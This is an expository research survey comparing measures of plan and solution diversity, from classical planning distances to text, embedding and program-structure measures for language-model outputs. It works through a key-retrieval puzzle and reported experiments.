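| State-sequence distance | 0.485 | 0.883 | 1 |

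Plans chosen for different actions were nearly twice as far apart in causal links and about a quarter further apart in states. Plans chosen for different links or states were less than half as far apart in actions. A system that seems versatile when measured by links or states may therefore be rearranging much the same actions. Links and states gave similar results on average, but the averages can hide large differences between individual pairs, such as 0.75 and 0.38 for the magnet and the hook.

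When all the plans in a set had about the same number of steps, the state-sequence distance tended to be the smallest and the causal-link distance the largest. The magnet and the hook follow the same pattern. Differences in plan length increased the state-sequence distance.

These figures come from one planner and one kind of problem, and each row of the table covers a different set of solved cases. The numbers for actions are also uncertain, because Nguyen and colleagues print the same results as the 2007 paper but a different formula for the action-set distance. The 2007 formula divides the number of unshared actions by |A(p)| + |A(q)|, which counts every shared action twice. For the magnet and the hook it gives 0.40 instead of 0.57, and for two nearly identical plans about half the value from the 2012 formula. The difference may be only a slip in the notation. If the experiments used the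 older formula, the newer one would lower the 1.985 and the 1.262 and raise the 0.461 and the 0.485.

A second series of experiments used LPG, a planner that starts with a flawed partial plan and repairs it step by step, which lets it handle larger problems. The researchers tested only the action-set distance, because it had been the hardest to enforce. Their modified planner, LPG-d, penalises repairs that bring a plan closer to one it has already found. In 2012 they gave it 266 combinations of d and k on each of four problems, with a limit of 300 seconds. It solved 161 on a problem about drivers and trucks (up from 109 in 2007, on an older computer), 242 on one about satellites (up from 211), 252 on one about storage (up from 225) and 210 on one about floor tiles. The modification clearly helped on one logistics problem, where LPG-d solved 176 combinations and the ordinary planner, run repeatedly,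 solved 107.

The researchers noticed that a large action-set distance sometimes came almost entirely from one plan having many more actions than the other. They therefore split the distance into the part due to each plan's unshared actions, and required each part to be at least a third of d. The 2012 results above include this rule. Without it, LPG-d solved only slightly more combinations, 168 instead of 161 on the driver problem and 257 instead of 252 on the storage problem.

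All these experiments measured search effort and the distances themselves. Nguyen's group assumed, but did not test, that users are less likely to value two plans equally if the plans differ in their actions, links or states. Kulkarni and colleagues provide some evidence from twenty licensed drivers, who watched plans for a simulated car and marked each action as explicable or not. They then tried to predict a plan's explicability score from its three distances to a plan that people would expect. A flexible statistical model accounted for 90% of the variation, but a linear model, which adds up the distances with fixed weights, accounted for only 54%. For a delivery robot, with just 40 ratings, the figures were 75% and 31%.

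The distances seem to contain information that matters to people, though no simple sum of them captures it well. A flexible model can also overfit a small sample. On 13 new driving problems, people gave higher scores to plans found with the model's help than to the lowest-cost plans. However, they were judging whether a car's behaviour made sense to them, not whether two plans used the same strategy.

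### Applying the distances to a language model's plan

A language model asked about the key might write "hang a magnet on some twine and fish it out". The three distances can be applied to that sentence only after someone has turned it into named actions, using the same names as the plans on the reference list. *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a safeguard that checks whether every step of a plan exists in a given library of actions. Kulkarni and colleagues had a similar problem without a language model. Some actions had different names in the car's own model and in the model of what drivers expected, so the researchers had to map the names between the two models before they could measure anything.

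The names of the actions can change the result, so anyone who writes the library is also choosing a granularity, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the library had "lower magnet" and "lower hook" instead of "lower string", and likewise for raising. The magnet and hook plans would share only the action of taking the string. Their action-set distance would rise from 0.57 to 0.89, and their causal-link distance from 0.75 to 1. Their state-sequence distance would stay at 0.38, provided the facts kept their names.

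Missing steps have a similar effect. The sentence about the twine doesn't mention picking anything up. If the translator records only fixing the magnet, lowering the string and raising it, the resulting plan is 0.40 away from the full magnet plan, although both describe the same solution. The translator has to add the unstated steps consistently for every system and for the reference list.

The action-set distance needs only the names of the actions. The causal-link and state distances also require a model of what the actions do. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (2025) compared action sequences from language models with sequences by people, and two of its measures use the actions alone. One gives little weight to their order. The other counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. That count would be two for the magnet plan and its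 swapped version. To compare the final states, the researchers first had to translate each sequence into a specification language that requires a definition of the planning problem.

A model of effects can also be used to check whether a plan works. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) runs each plan through the plan checker VAL and simulates the states one action at a time. In one example, the language model's plan begins by picking up a block that is not on the table, which the rules of the task forbid. The simulation therefore contains only the starting state, so there is no sequence of states to compare with another plan's.

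Evaluators get no such warning from the action-set distance. A plan to lower the string before attaching the magnet has an action-set distance of 0 from the working magnet plan, but would not move the key. Only a correct answer counts as a solution, so evaluators have to check that a plan works before measuring its distance from the list.

These requirements are easiest to meet for tasks about objects, where the possible actions and their effects are fairly clear. The coloured-cube problem has no ready-made list of actions. Someone could invent one, with entries such as "split into cases" and "count the arrangements", but the distances would depend heavily on how finely they divided the reasoning.

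## Correcting plan distances that mislead

Distances can mislead even when every plan uses the same names for the same actions. They can be large between plans that differ only in unimportant ways, which makes a system appear to miss strategies that nobody needs. They can also be small between plans that differ in the one important action, which hides strategies the system did miss.

### Differences that don't matter

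Suppose someone empties the cupboard before retrieving the key. They take out the hook, the tape, the screwdriver, the coin, the vacuum cleaner and its hose, fit the hose, and then use the magnet as usual. This cupboard plan contains the five actions of the magnet plan and seven pointless ones, so the action-set distance between the two is 7/12, or 0.58. That is slightly more than the 0.57 between the magnet and hook plans. Padding increases the causal-link distance less, to 0.29, because most of the extra actions do nothing that a later action needs.

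Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, discuss a measure that counts the actions found in only one of two plans. A planner can raise this count without limit by padding a plan with truck trips back and forth between two places.

Interchangeable objects cause another false difference. Suppose the drawer holds two identical magnets. The task description gives them different names, so on all three distances a plan that uses one magnet is as far from a plan that uses the other as it is from the hook plan. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* gives a larger example, with two 15-step plans for moving crates that are identical except that one uses truck0 and the other truck1. Nine of the 15 actions name the truck, so the action-set distance is 0.75.

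Reordering is harder to judge. Swapping the first two steps of the magnet plan hardly matters, but the same paper treats two crate plans as different because they achieve the parts of the goal in a different order. The two plans consist of the same 15 actions, so their action-set distance is 0, but one puts down a certain crate at step 10 and the other only at the end.

### One action that matters

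The screwdriver plan leaves a hole in the ground. A second version ends by putting the grate back, which matters to anyone walking past. The two versions share four of five actions, so their action-set distance is 0.20. Adding a pointless "take coin" to the original plan would also produce a version 0.20 away from it. The screwdriver and coin plans leave the same hole but are 0.67 apart, so any threshold low enough to separate the two screwdriver versions would also separate the screwdriver plan from the coin plan.

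Plan distances mislead more when plans are longer, because the routine steps they share reduce the measured distance. If every plan began with the same ten preparations, such as moving a bicycle and fetching a torch, the magnet and screwdriver plans would be 0.47 apart instead of 1.

### Remedies that use only the plans

Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014), in *Evaluating Diversity in Classical Planning*, found that two existing measures failed to tell similar plans apart or to identify plans with unnecessary actions. One of the measures they introduced, uniqueness, rates two plans as either the same or different. Katz and Sohrabi (2020) explain in *Reshaping Diverse Planning* that two plans count as the same under this measure if they contain the same actions in any order, or if one contains every action of the other.

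Uniqueness removes both padding and reordering, so the cupboard plan counts as the same as the magnet plan. But two identical magnets still count as different, and the plan that puts the grate back now counts as the same as the plan that leaves the hole. Uniqueness also can't divide plans into groups by itself, because a plan that uses a string with both a magnet and a hook would count as the same as the magnet plan and the same as the hook plan, even though those two count as different from each other.

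Goldman and Kuter (2015) criticised the earlier measures more broadly in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, arguing that they had no theoretical basis and could give inconsistent results for the same plans. According to *Behaviour Planning*, they also showed that such measures can break rules that a distance should obey, such as the triangle inequality, which requires the direct distance between two plans to be no longer than the distance through a third.

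The 2007 formula for the action-set distance violates the triangle inequality. It puts the magnet and hook plans 0.40 apart, but each is only 0.17 from the plan with both tools on the string, for a total of 0.33 (0.17 is rounded up). The 2012 formula just satisfies the inequality, because the two shorter distances are 2/7 each and add up to exactly 4/7, the distance between the magnet and hook plans.

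Goldman and Kuter proposed to measure how surprising one plan is to someone who already knows the other. The theory behind this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. No program can compute it in general, but Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008), in *Normalized Information Distance*, explain that ordinary compression software can approximate it. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression, and xy is the two texts joined together, the normalised compression distance is

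[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two written plans compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If they have nothing in common, the joined text compresses to about 220 bytes and the distance is 1. If the second plan mostly repeats the first, the joined text might compress to only 130 bytes, and the distance is then 0.25.

This measure needs no model of the actions, and it accounts for order and repetition. Goldman and Kuter compared it with the earlier measures and found strengths and weaknesses in each. They also used it to choose varied examples for a program that learns how to break tasks into smaller ones. Its main limit is that it compares the text of plans. *Behaviour Planning* reports that the measure has trouble with differences in naming and in how plans are written down. For example, calling the magnet a "neodymium disc" in one plan would increase the distance without changing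 anything about the key.

### Treating reordered plans as one

Evaluators can also declare certain plans equivalent instead of measuring the distance between them. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea did this in 2020 with unordered top-quality planning. Top-quality planning means finding all plans up to a cost limit, and the unordered version requires only one plan from each group of plans that contain the same actions in different orders. Reordering is transitive, so every plan belongs to exactly one group and evaluators don't have to choose a distance threshold.

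Katz and Sohrabi use a similar idea to generate varied plans. Their program finds a plan, rewrites the task so that this plan and its reorderings are no longer allowed, and runs the planner again. It then selects a varied subset by whichever measure the user prefers. This works with any ordinary planner. In their experiments, it solved more tasks than the best existing programs, and its plans had lower costs and more variety.

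Merging reordered plans doesn't solve the problem of the two magnets, and it erases differences in order that matter, such as signalling before or after changing lanes. A cost limit removes some padded plans, but it can also exclude unpadded ones. If each action in the key puzzle costs 1, the grate and vacuum plans cost 4 and the string plans cost 5. A limit of 4 would exclude every string plan, while a limit of 5 would admit them along with the screwdriver plan plus one pointless action.

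### Comparing unavoidable subgoals

A better test of whether an action matters is what it contributes to the goal. A *landmark* is a condition that every working plan must satisfy at some point. Some landmarks offer a choice. In the key puzzle, nobody can get the key without first lowering the line, opening the grate or fitting the hose, so every plan makes at least one of these three facts true. Bryce (2014), in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning*, compares the options that two plans take. If there are n landmarks with a choice, and φ(p) is the set of options in landmark φ that plan p satisfies, the distance is the sum over all these landmarks of

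|φ(p) △ φ(q)| / |φ(p) ∪ φ(q)|

divided by n. The symbol △ stands for the options that only one of the two plans satisfies.

With the single landmark above, the magnet and hook plans are 0 apart, since both lower the line, and the magnet and screwdriver plans are 1 apart. A second magnet makes no difference. Bryce's own example is a journey from one place to another through any of four places in between. A detour that returns to the same place adds two actions but leaves the landmark distance at 0. So does a change of truck, even though it replaces every action in the plan. (For the detour Bryce prints an action-set distance of 2/6. His formula gives 2/4, and 2/6 is what the 2007 formula would give.)

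To test the measure, Bryce built DLAMA, an extension of the planner LAMA. DLAMA picks one option from each landmark, as different as possible from its earlier picks, and uses LAMA to find a plan that satisfies them. He compared it with two planners that look for plans with different actions. Plans that were far apart by landmarks were also far apart by actions, but the reverse did not hold. This fits the cases above, in which padding and renaming changed a plan's actions but not how it reached the goal.

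The result depends on which landmarks the program finds. Every plan for the key also requires someone to pick up at least one of the magnet, hook, tape, screwdriver, coin and vacuum cleaner. If the program adds this landmark, the distance between the magnet and hook plans rises from 0 to 0.5, and all six solutions become distinguishable. In Bryce's example of the opposite problem, two routes lead to the same intermediate place. LAMA doesn't find the landmark that would separate them, so DLAMA finds only two of four distinct plans.

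Padding a plan with unnecessary steps can also make it count as different. The cupboard plan lowers the line and fits the hose, so it satisfies two options where the magnet plan satisfies one, and the distance between them is 0.5. Bryce states that a distance above 0 guarantees a different causal route to the goal. That seems too strong, because the key comes up on the magnet in both plans.

*Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* offers a similar measure that takes less work. It takes the parts of the goal straight from the task description and compares the steps at which each plan achieves them. The two truck plans are then 0 apart, and the two reordered crate plans are 0.33 apart. The paper also tried keeping only the order that a plan's actions require, but the truck plans then came out even less alike than when their action sets were compared.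 Neither version would help with the key task, whose goal has a single part. The screwdriver and vacuum plans both achieve it at step four, so they would be identical under the goal-based measure.

### Adding knowledge of the subject

Coman and Muñoz-Avila call distances based on actions or states quantitative, because they treat any two different actions as equally different. In a war game, attacking with a battering ram is as far from attacking with a catapult as from building fortifications. A qualitative distance uses knowledge of the subject, so it can set the distance between the ram and the catapult to 0, since both are siege engines, and keep fortifications distant from both because they are defensive.

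They tested this on Wargus, a strategy game in which units such as archers attack or guard places on a map. Their qualitative distance put two plans 1 apart if different types of unit do the attacking, and 0 apart otherwise. A planner generated sets of four plans using this distance, a count of unshared actions, or some random choices. The researchers then ran the plans in the game and counted the different scores in each set. Sets averaged about 3.2 different scores with the qualitative distance, 2.3 with the action count and 1.1 with random choices. The action count also tended to add unnecessary actions to plans, which the qualitative distance generally avoided.

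The test somewhat favoured the rule, since the researchers had chosen unit types partly because losing different units deducts different numbers of points. Still, the test shows that a small amount of knowledge may be enough. But the rule would be useless for crates or keys, and it ignores where and when the units attack. *Behaviour Planning* adds that there is no accepted way to determine how much knowledge such a distance needs.

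### Counting behaviours

*Behaviour Planning* replaces the distance with a list of features. Someone who knows the task names the features that matter and the possible values of each. A plan's *behaviour* is its combination of values, and the *behaviour count* of a set of plans is the number of different combinations in it. If f₁, …, fₙ are the features, the count for a set P is

|{(f₁(p), …, fₙ(p)) : p in P}|

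The paper's example is a planetary rover task with two features, the order in which rovers collect three samples and how many rovers the plan uses. The paper compares two sets of three plans. The first set scores higher on action distance (0.81 against 0.55) and state distance (0.47 against 0.29), but it contains two behaviours while the second contains three.

The list of features now determines the granularity. The key puzzle has six behaviours if the only feature is the tool, three if it is the general method, and two if it is whether the grate stays in place. Using both tool and method gives 6 × 3 = 18 combinations, but only six are possible, so a reference list must leave out the other 12.

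When a feature is numerical, someone also has to decide which values count as the same. *From Stories to Cities to Games* scores land-use plans for a Scottish town from 0 to 100 and sorts the scores into ranges, with one boundary at 20. Plans that score 19 and 21 therefore count as different on that feature, even though plans that score 21 and 29 count as the same.

Some features bring back the old errors. One of the three in the paper's experiments is the number of actions in a plan, which would make the 12-action cupboard plan in the key puzzle a new behaviour. But another is the number of resources a plan uses, regardless of which ones, so swapping two identical trucks has no effect.

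The experiments compared three planners on 1,450 planning tasks. FBI finds a plan, forbids its whole behaviour and searches again. FI, from the work of Katz and Sohrabi, forbids only the plan and its reorderings. SymK lists the lowest-cost plans without selecting for variety. The researchers asked for five plans of the lowest possible cost. The totals below cover only the tasks that all the planners in each comparison solved.

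| Tasks compared | Planner and selection | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 183 | FBI | 812 |
| 183 | FI, five plans chosen for the highest behaviour count | 653 |
| 183 | FI, first five plans | 614 |
| 131 | FBI | 567 |
| 131 | FI, five plans chosen for large action distances | 332 |
| 393 | FI, first five plans | 1,301 |
| 393 | FI, five plans chosen for large action distances | 1,256 |
| 393 | SymK | 973 |

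FBI averaged more than four different behaviours among five plans. It has an advantage because it searches for what the researchers counted, but FI's plans still showed fewer behaviours when chosen by the same count. Choosing FI's plans for large action distances did no better than taking the first five. When plan cost could be up to twice the minimum, the two methods were again almost equal, at 1,471 and 1,455.

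FBI produced more varied plans but solved far fewer tasks. It found five lowest-cost plans for 213 of the 1,450 tasks, while the versions of FI did so for between 404 and 587. With the looser cost limit, FBI solved only 65. The researchers blame its basic way of encoding tasks, which they expect to improve.

They also treat FI's lead over SymK as evidence that behaviour count measures diversity, because FI is designed to vary its plans and SymK isn't. This shows that the count responds to whether a planner is designed to vary its plans. They didn't ask any users, so the experiment doesn't show whether the three features match what a user would call a different plan.

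Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the approach to tasks that have a simulator but no written model of the actions. They compared their planner with a simple version that only ruled out repeated plans. On the 104 tasks for which both found five plans, the full planner produced 452 behaviours and the simple one 252. Again the full planner solved fewer tasks (108 against 201), and it took almost five minutes per task instead of half a minute. Its logic also needs a separate true-or-false statement for each numeric value, which makes it hard to ask for a score above or below some level.

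*From Stories to Cities to Games* tried behaviour planning on three practical cases, using different features for each. For a town, the features were scores for sustainability and for the mix of land uses. For a version of the Aladdin story, the feature was who marries whom at the end. For a stretch of a Super Mario game, it was whether Mario kills at least one enemy or avoids them all. Two Mario playthroughs could share most of their button presses and still count as different, and action sets handle such cases badly. The paper shows that planners can work with these features, but it doesn't compare them with the judgement of authors, town planners or players.

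The newest application, *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), generates scenarios of possible wars and shipping disruptions, and counts two as different only if they end differently on the factors an analyst has chosen. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With at most five events per scenario, the program found eight of these. This rule suits an organisation that wants to prepare for outcomes. Under the same rule, the key puzzle would have only one strategy if the only factor were having the key.

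### What less knowledge costs

The next table applies several of these measures to the small cases above. It compares the first three cases with the plain magnet plan, and the last with the plain screwdriver plan. Someone who cares about the hole in the ground would want the first three comparisons to come out as "same" and the last as "different".

| Measure | What people must supply | Cupboard plan | Second magnet | Tools taken in another order | Grate put back |
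|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-set distance | action names | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Uniqueness | action names | same | different | same | same |
| Merging reorderings | action names | different | different | same | different |
| Landmark distance, one landmark | a model of the actions | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour count, by method | one feature | same | same | same | same |
| Behaviour count, by method and final state of the grate | two features | same | same | same | different |

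Measures that use less knowledge of the subject produce more false differences. Action names alone don't show that two magnets are interchangeable. A model of the actions helps, and a well-chosen feature removes the false differences altogether. But the measure in the last row works only because someone had already thought of the hole. Behaviour count ignores any difference that nobody listed, so adding the wrong knowledge leads to false similarities instead.

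Using knowledge also takes work. *From Stories to Cities to Games* notes that its method requires people to design the features, and suggests that programs might one day learn them from data or user feedback. Designing features for one puzzle takes little work, but a test with several hundred unrelated problems needs several hundred lists of features. Yang and colleagues' coders did comparable work when they defined the strategies for each contest problem separately.

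## Comparing solutions written as text or as code

Language models usually answer in sentences, equations or program code, which must be translated into named actions before plan distances can be calculated. Researchers who compare thousands of answers mostly skip this translation and measure how much the original answers differ.

### Words, meanings and equations

The simplest measures compare words. The *bigram distance* treats a solution as the collection of its pairs of neighbouring words. Its formula is that of the action-set distance, with word pairs in place of actions. Consider three answers to the key puzzle:

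- Tie a magnet to a string, lower it and pull the key up.
- Attach some twine to a magnet, then fish the key out.
- Take a screwdriver to the grate, lift it and pull the key up.

The first two describe the same solution but share only 3 of 19 word pairs, so they are 0.84 apart. The first and third use different methods but share 5 of 19, so they are 0.74 apart. The paraphrase is therefore further from the original than the solution that uses a different method. Self-BLEU, a related measure, has the same weakness because it scores each solution in a set by the word sequences it shares with the others. The set's diversity is one minus the average score.

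*Embedding distance* is meant to compare meanings. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A good embedding model should place "string" and "twine" close together. But a single vector mixes the method with everything else in the text, and every answer to the puzzle is about the same key and grate, so answers that use different methods can still be close together. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection for long mathematical solutions, where the vector combines the strategy with calculation details and narrative style.

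*Distinct equations*, a measure designed for mathematics, is the number of different equations in a set of solutions divided by the total number of equations. Suppose two solutions to the coloured-cube problem both work by arranging all nine cubes. One contains the equation 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260, and the other has two equations, 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 362,880/288 and 362,880/288 = 1,260. If the program compares equations exactly as written, all three are different, so the set gets the highest possible score of 1 even though it contains only one strategy.

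### Comparing summarised steps

Ju and colleagues wanted a distance that ignores such details. Their measure, Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD), has four steps:

1. A language model summarises each solution as a short list of steps.
2. An embedding model converts each step into a vector.
3. A program finds, for each step in the shorter list, the closest step in the longer list.
4. The distance between the solutions is the average of these smallest distances.

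If the shorter list has the steps a₁, …, aₘ, the longer has b₁, …, bₙ, and d is the embedding distance between two steps, then

RPD = (1/m) · [minⱼ d(a₁, bⱼ) + … + minⱼ d(aₘ, bⱼ)]

The next table uses made-up distances to show the calculation for two solutions to the cube problem. The nine-cube argument has two steps, and the solution that uses three cases has three.

| | Split by colour of spare cube | Count the towers in each case | Add the counts |
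|---|---|---|---|
| Each tower determines the ninth cube | **0.30** | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Count arrangements of nine cubes | 0.50 | **0.20** | 0.50 |

The smallest distances in the two rows are 0.30 and 0.20, so the RPD is 0.25.

Because the calculation starts from the shorter list, the distance between a solution and a more detailed version of it should be small. The order of the steps makes no difference, so taking the magnet before the string would not create a new strategy. But RPD shares a defect with the uniqueness measure for plans. Suppose one solution is to remove the grate and take the key, and another adds putting the grate back. Every step in the shorter solution has a perfect match in the longer one, so the RPD is 0. Averaging can also hide a difference in a decisive step. If four of five steps have matches 0.05 away and the decisive step is 0.60 from its closest match, the RPD is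 only 0.16.

Ju and colleagues tested RPD on 100 mathematics problems, each with at least ten long solutions written by a language model. Each method picked the two solutions it rated as most different, and a language-model judge decided whether they used different strategies. The judge found different strategies in RPD's pairs for 53% of the problems, compared with 48% for embeddings of whole summaries, 44% for a language model choosing from the summaries, 40% for embeddings of the full texts and 27% for random choice.

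These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many problems had at least two strategies among their solutions. The 100 problems came from a pool of 1,600. In an earlier check, a language model found that for 58% of the pool, all the solutions followed essentially one strategy. By that standard, only about 42 of the 100 problems should have had a pair of solutions with different strategies, but RPD apparently found such pairs for 53. Chance could explain part of the gap, but the two checks probably also differed in what they counted as different strategies.

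RPD did help with choosing training examples. Ju and colleagues trained one small model on three varied solutions to each of 100 problems, and another on single solutions to 300 problems. The two did about equally well with one attempt per problem. With 16 attempts, the model trained on varied solutions scored an average of 2.8 percentage points higher.

### From pairs to a whole set

All these distances except Self-BLEU and distinct equations compare two solutions at a time, so researchers need a rule for scoring a set. Averaging over all pairs can hide a rare alternative. Suppose a system fishes for the key with a magnet five times and uses the vacuum cleaner once, and the distance between two solutions is 1 if their methods differ and 0 otherwise. Only 5 of the 15 pairs differ, so the average is 0.33. When Ju and colleagues looked for problems with an alternative worth keeping, they calculated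 each solution's average distance from the others and took the largest, which in this example is the vacuum solution's score of 1.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*, start from a count. If experts have marked every pair of solutions as identical or different, one can draw a link between identical solutions, and the number of unconnected groups is the number of strategies. Experts could not review all the pairs that language models produce, so Li and colleagues replaced their judgement with either embedding distance or edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Links now have strengths instead of being present or absent, and counting groups no longer works. The researchers therefore calculate a score from the Laplacian, a matrix that records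 how strongly the solutions are linked. For M solutions, the main version of the score is

M − (λ₁ + … + λₘ)/M

where the λs are the M eigenvalues of the matrix (numbers that describe how tightly the network is connected). The formula looks more elaborate than it is. The eigenvalues of an ordinary Laplacian add up to twice the total similarity of all the pairs, so the score equals

1 + (M − 1) · (average distance between pairs)

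The score ranges from 1, when all the solutions are identical, to M, when they have nothing in common. Values in between do not necessarily equal the number of strategies. For example, five magnet solutions and one vacuum solution score 2.67, while three of each score 4, although both sets contain two methods.

Li and colleagues found that, across a range of models, higher divergence went with more correct answers in five of six comparisons covering mathematics, programming and mazes. They measured divergence on 50 problems and success on 50 others. But the scoring put weaker models at a disadvantage on divergence. A model with no correct solution to a problem received a divergence of 0, and a model with too few had its own solutions duplicated to reach the required number, which lowered its score. The researchers also chose whichever distance measure performed best on each task, which makes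 a relationship easier to find. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the score measures variety of strategy.

### Shared set-up and paraphrase

Few of these measures had been tested against human judgements of strategy. Lee and colleagues built such a test from 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each problem had four pairs, two that the researchers considered the same approach and two that they considered different. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees judged the pairs without seeing those labels, and each pair received two judgements.

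The annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half. Agreement reached 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, which includes the coloured cubes problem. Each figure comes from only a few problems, but the dispute over inclusion–exclusion may be typical of counting and probability.

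Bigram and embedding distance were both too large for some pairs of solutions with the same approach and too small for some pairs with different approaches. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but handled the algebra differently, and a third used another mechanism in similar notation. Both measures put the two discriminant solutions further apart than the pair with different mechanisms.

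One cause is text that most solutions to a problem have in common, such as the restated question, the first steps and the form of the final answer. To estimate the amount, Lee and colleagues calculated the share of a problem's correct solutions that contain each word, then averaged it over all the words in the solutions. The median across problems was 61.2%. This somewhat overstates the amount of shared set-up, because words like "the" and "is" appear in nearly every solution. Still, both measures were noticeably worse at separating approaches on problems with above-median overlap.

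The other cause is paraphrase. Lee and colleagues had solutions rewritten without changing their approach, for instance by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. After these small changes, solutions with the same approach were further apart than original solutions with different approaches. Rewriting the whole presentation as well added little more distance. The comparison is severe, since only the solutions that shared an approach had been rewritten. But systems differ in how they write, and a measure this sensitive to wording could make a system appear to use strategies it never used.

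### Telling two approaches from three

The researchers then tested whether five measures could rank sets of solutions by variety: bigram distance, Self-BLEU, embedding distance, distinct equations and RPD. A language-model judge first sorted correct solutions by approach. For every problem with enough solutions, the researchers drew 500 pairs of four-solution sets, in which one set covered exactly one more approach than the other. A measure succeeded if it gave the more varied set the higher score, and guessing would succeed half the time.

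The measures were good at distinguishing one approach from two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. The pattern was the same for solutions from three different models, for sets of six, for four other embedding models and for the harder problems of OlympiadBench.

Part of this decline comes from averaging. An example is four solutions spread as evenly as possible across approaches, compared using a perfect distance that is 0 within an approach and 1 between approaches.

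| Approaches in the set | Pairs that differ | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 |

The second approach raises the average by 0.67, while the third and fourth add only 0.17 each. A perfect distance would still rank every pair of sets correctly, but if the distance also responds to wording, a much smaller error can change the ranking when the true gain is 0.17.

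Lee and colleagues also compared single pairs to remove the effect of averaging. The measures performed about as well as they had at distinguishing one approach from two. Many errors remained, which the researchers attribute to the distances themselves. Embedding distance did worst for all three models. Bigram distance, which counts shared word pairs, did best for two of them, and RPD was no better than bigram distance despite its summaries and matching. Ju and colleagues reported a more favourable result for RPD. Both results may be right, because RPD was designed for very long solutions, and finding the most different pair among ten or more is a different task from ranking ordinary pairs.

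These errors matter most when two systems are hard to tell apart, such as one that knows three methods and one that knows four. A missed-alternative rate is meant to compare such systems, but the measures are least reliable for them. Few evaluators need help to tell a system that always uses the magnet from one that uses several methods.

### Rewarding variety in training

If a diversity measure responds to both wording and strategy, a model rewarded for a high score can vary whichever is easier to change. Lee and colleagues looked for this effect in two training methods that reward both correct answers and variety. DQO rewards embedding diversity, while DIVER rewards either text diversity, based on shared word sequences, or equation diversity. They compared these with GRPO, a standard method that here rewarded only correct answers.

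They measured the result as the expected number of approaches in 16 correct solutions. If a judge has sorted M correct solutions into groups of sizes n₁, n₂, …, and C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x, the expected number in N solutions is the sum, over all groups, of

1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)

Each term is the chance that at least one of the N solutions comes from that group. Suppose 60 of 64 solutions fish for the key with a magnet and four use the vacuum cleaner. A sample of 16 is certain to include the magnet and has a 69% chance of including the vacuum cleaner, so the expected number of groups is 1.69. Almost a third of such samples would therefore miss a strategy that the system can produce.

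The table shows the results for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5. Accuracy is the percentage of OlympiadBench problems solved in one attempt.

| Training | 3B accuracy | 3B approaches | 7B accuracy | 7B approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.19 | 2.302 | 19.10 | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 27.81 | 1.786 | 37.08 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 26.48 | 1.853 | 31.86 | 1.508 |
| DIVER, text | 28.22 | 1.519 | 38.36 | 1.524 |
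| DIVER, equations | 29.31 | 1.884 | 39.42 | 1.573 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than the model it started from. A different language-model judge also found fewer approaches after training. For the larger model, all three methods that rewarded variety ended with fewer approaches than GRPO, which did not reward it. The differences between methods are less certain than the overall loss. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training three times, GRPO averaged 1.707 approaches, the other methods averaged between 1.613 and 1.753, and the ranges overlapped. The count covers only problems that every version of the smaller model could solve at least 16 times, so it leaves out the hardest ones.

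DIVER did preserve the text and equation diversity it rewarded. To find out where this diversity came from, Lee and colleagues split text diversity into two parts:

text diversity = α · (average distance within approaches) + (1 − α) · (average distance between approaches)

Here α is the share of pairs that use the same approach. The score can rise because solutions with the same approach become more different in wording, because solutions with different approaches do, or because fewer pairs share an approach. Between the 25th and the 100th training step, 80.6% of the gain came from more varied wording among solutions with the same approach. This share is so high partly because a model with one or two approaches per problem produces mostly same-approach pairs, which therefore carry most of the weight in the score. Equation diversity also rose sharply within approaches and stayed fairly constant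 between them.

### Comparing the structure of programs

Programs are easier to compare than prose because a programming language has a fixed grammar and an evaluator can run a program to see what it does.

*The Invisible Lottery* (Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) classifies programs by their grammar. Its classifier converts a program into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the program's instructions fit together, and looks for patterns that identify a family of algorithms. The Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it, have five families, including plain recursion, in which a function calls itself, and a loop that stores only the last two numbers. The classifier labelled 5.2% of the outputs unknown because no family reached a confidence of 0.3.

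This method resembles the lists of features in behaviour planning and has the same drawback, because people had to write the patterns separately for each of 11 tasks. But it assigns every program to an entry on a list of families, so an evaluator can see at once which families a model did not use. A method without a pattern can only be labelled as unknown or mislabelled.

The classifier labeled 87 of 100 sample programs correctly. Its accuracy ranged from about 82% for programs that evaluate arithmetic expressions to about 95% for programs that visit every node of a tree. It mostly confused families with similar structures, such as dynamic programming that starts from the whole problem and dynamic programming that starts from the smallest cases. Narula and colleagues also compared the classifier with a language-model judge on 110 programs, and the two gave the same label to 80. For 17 of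 the other 30, both labels were correct but one was more specific.

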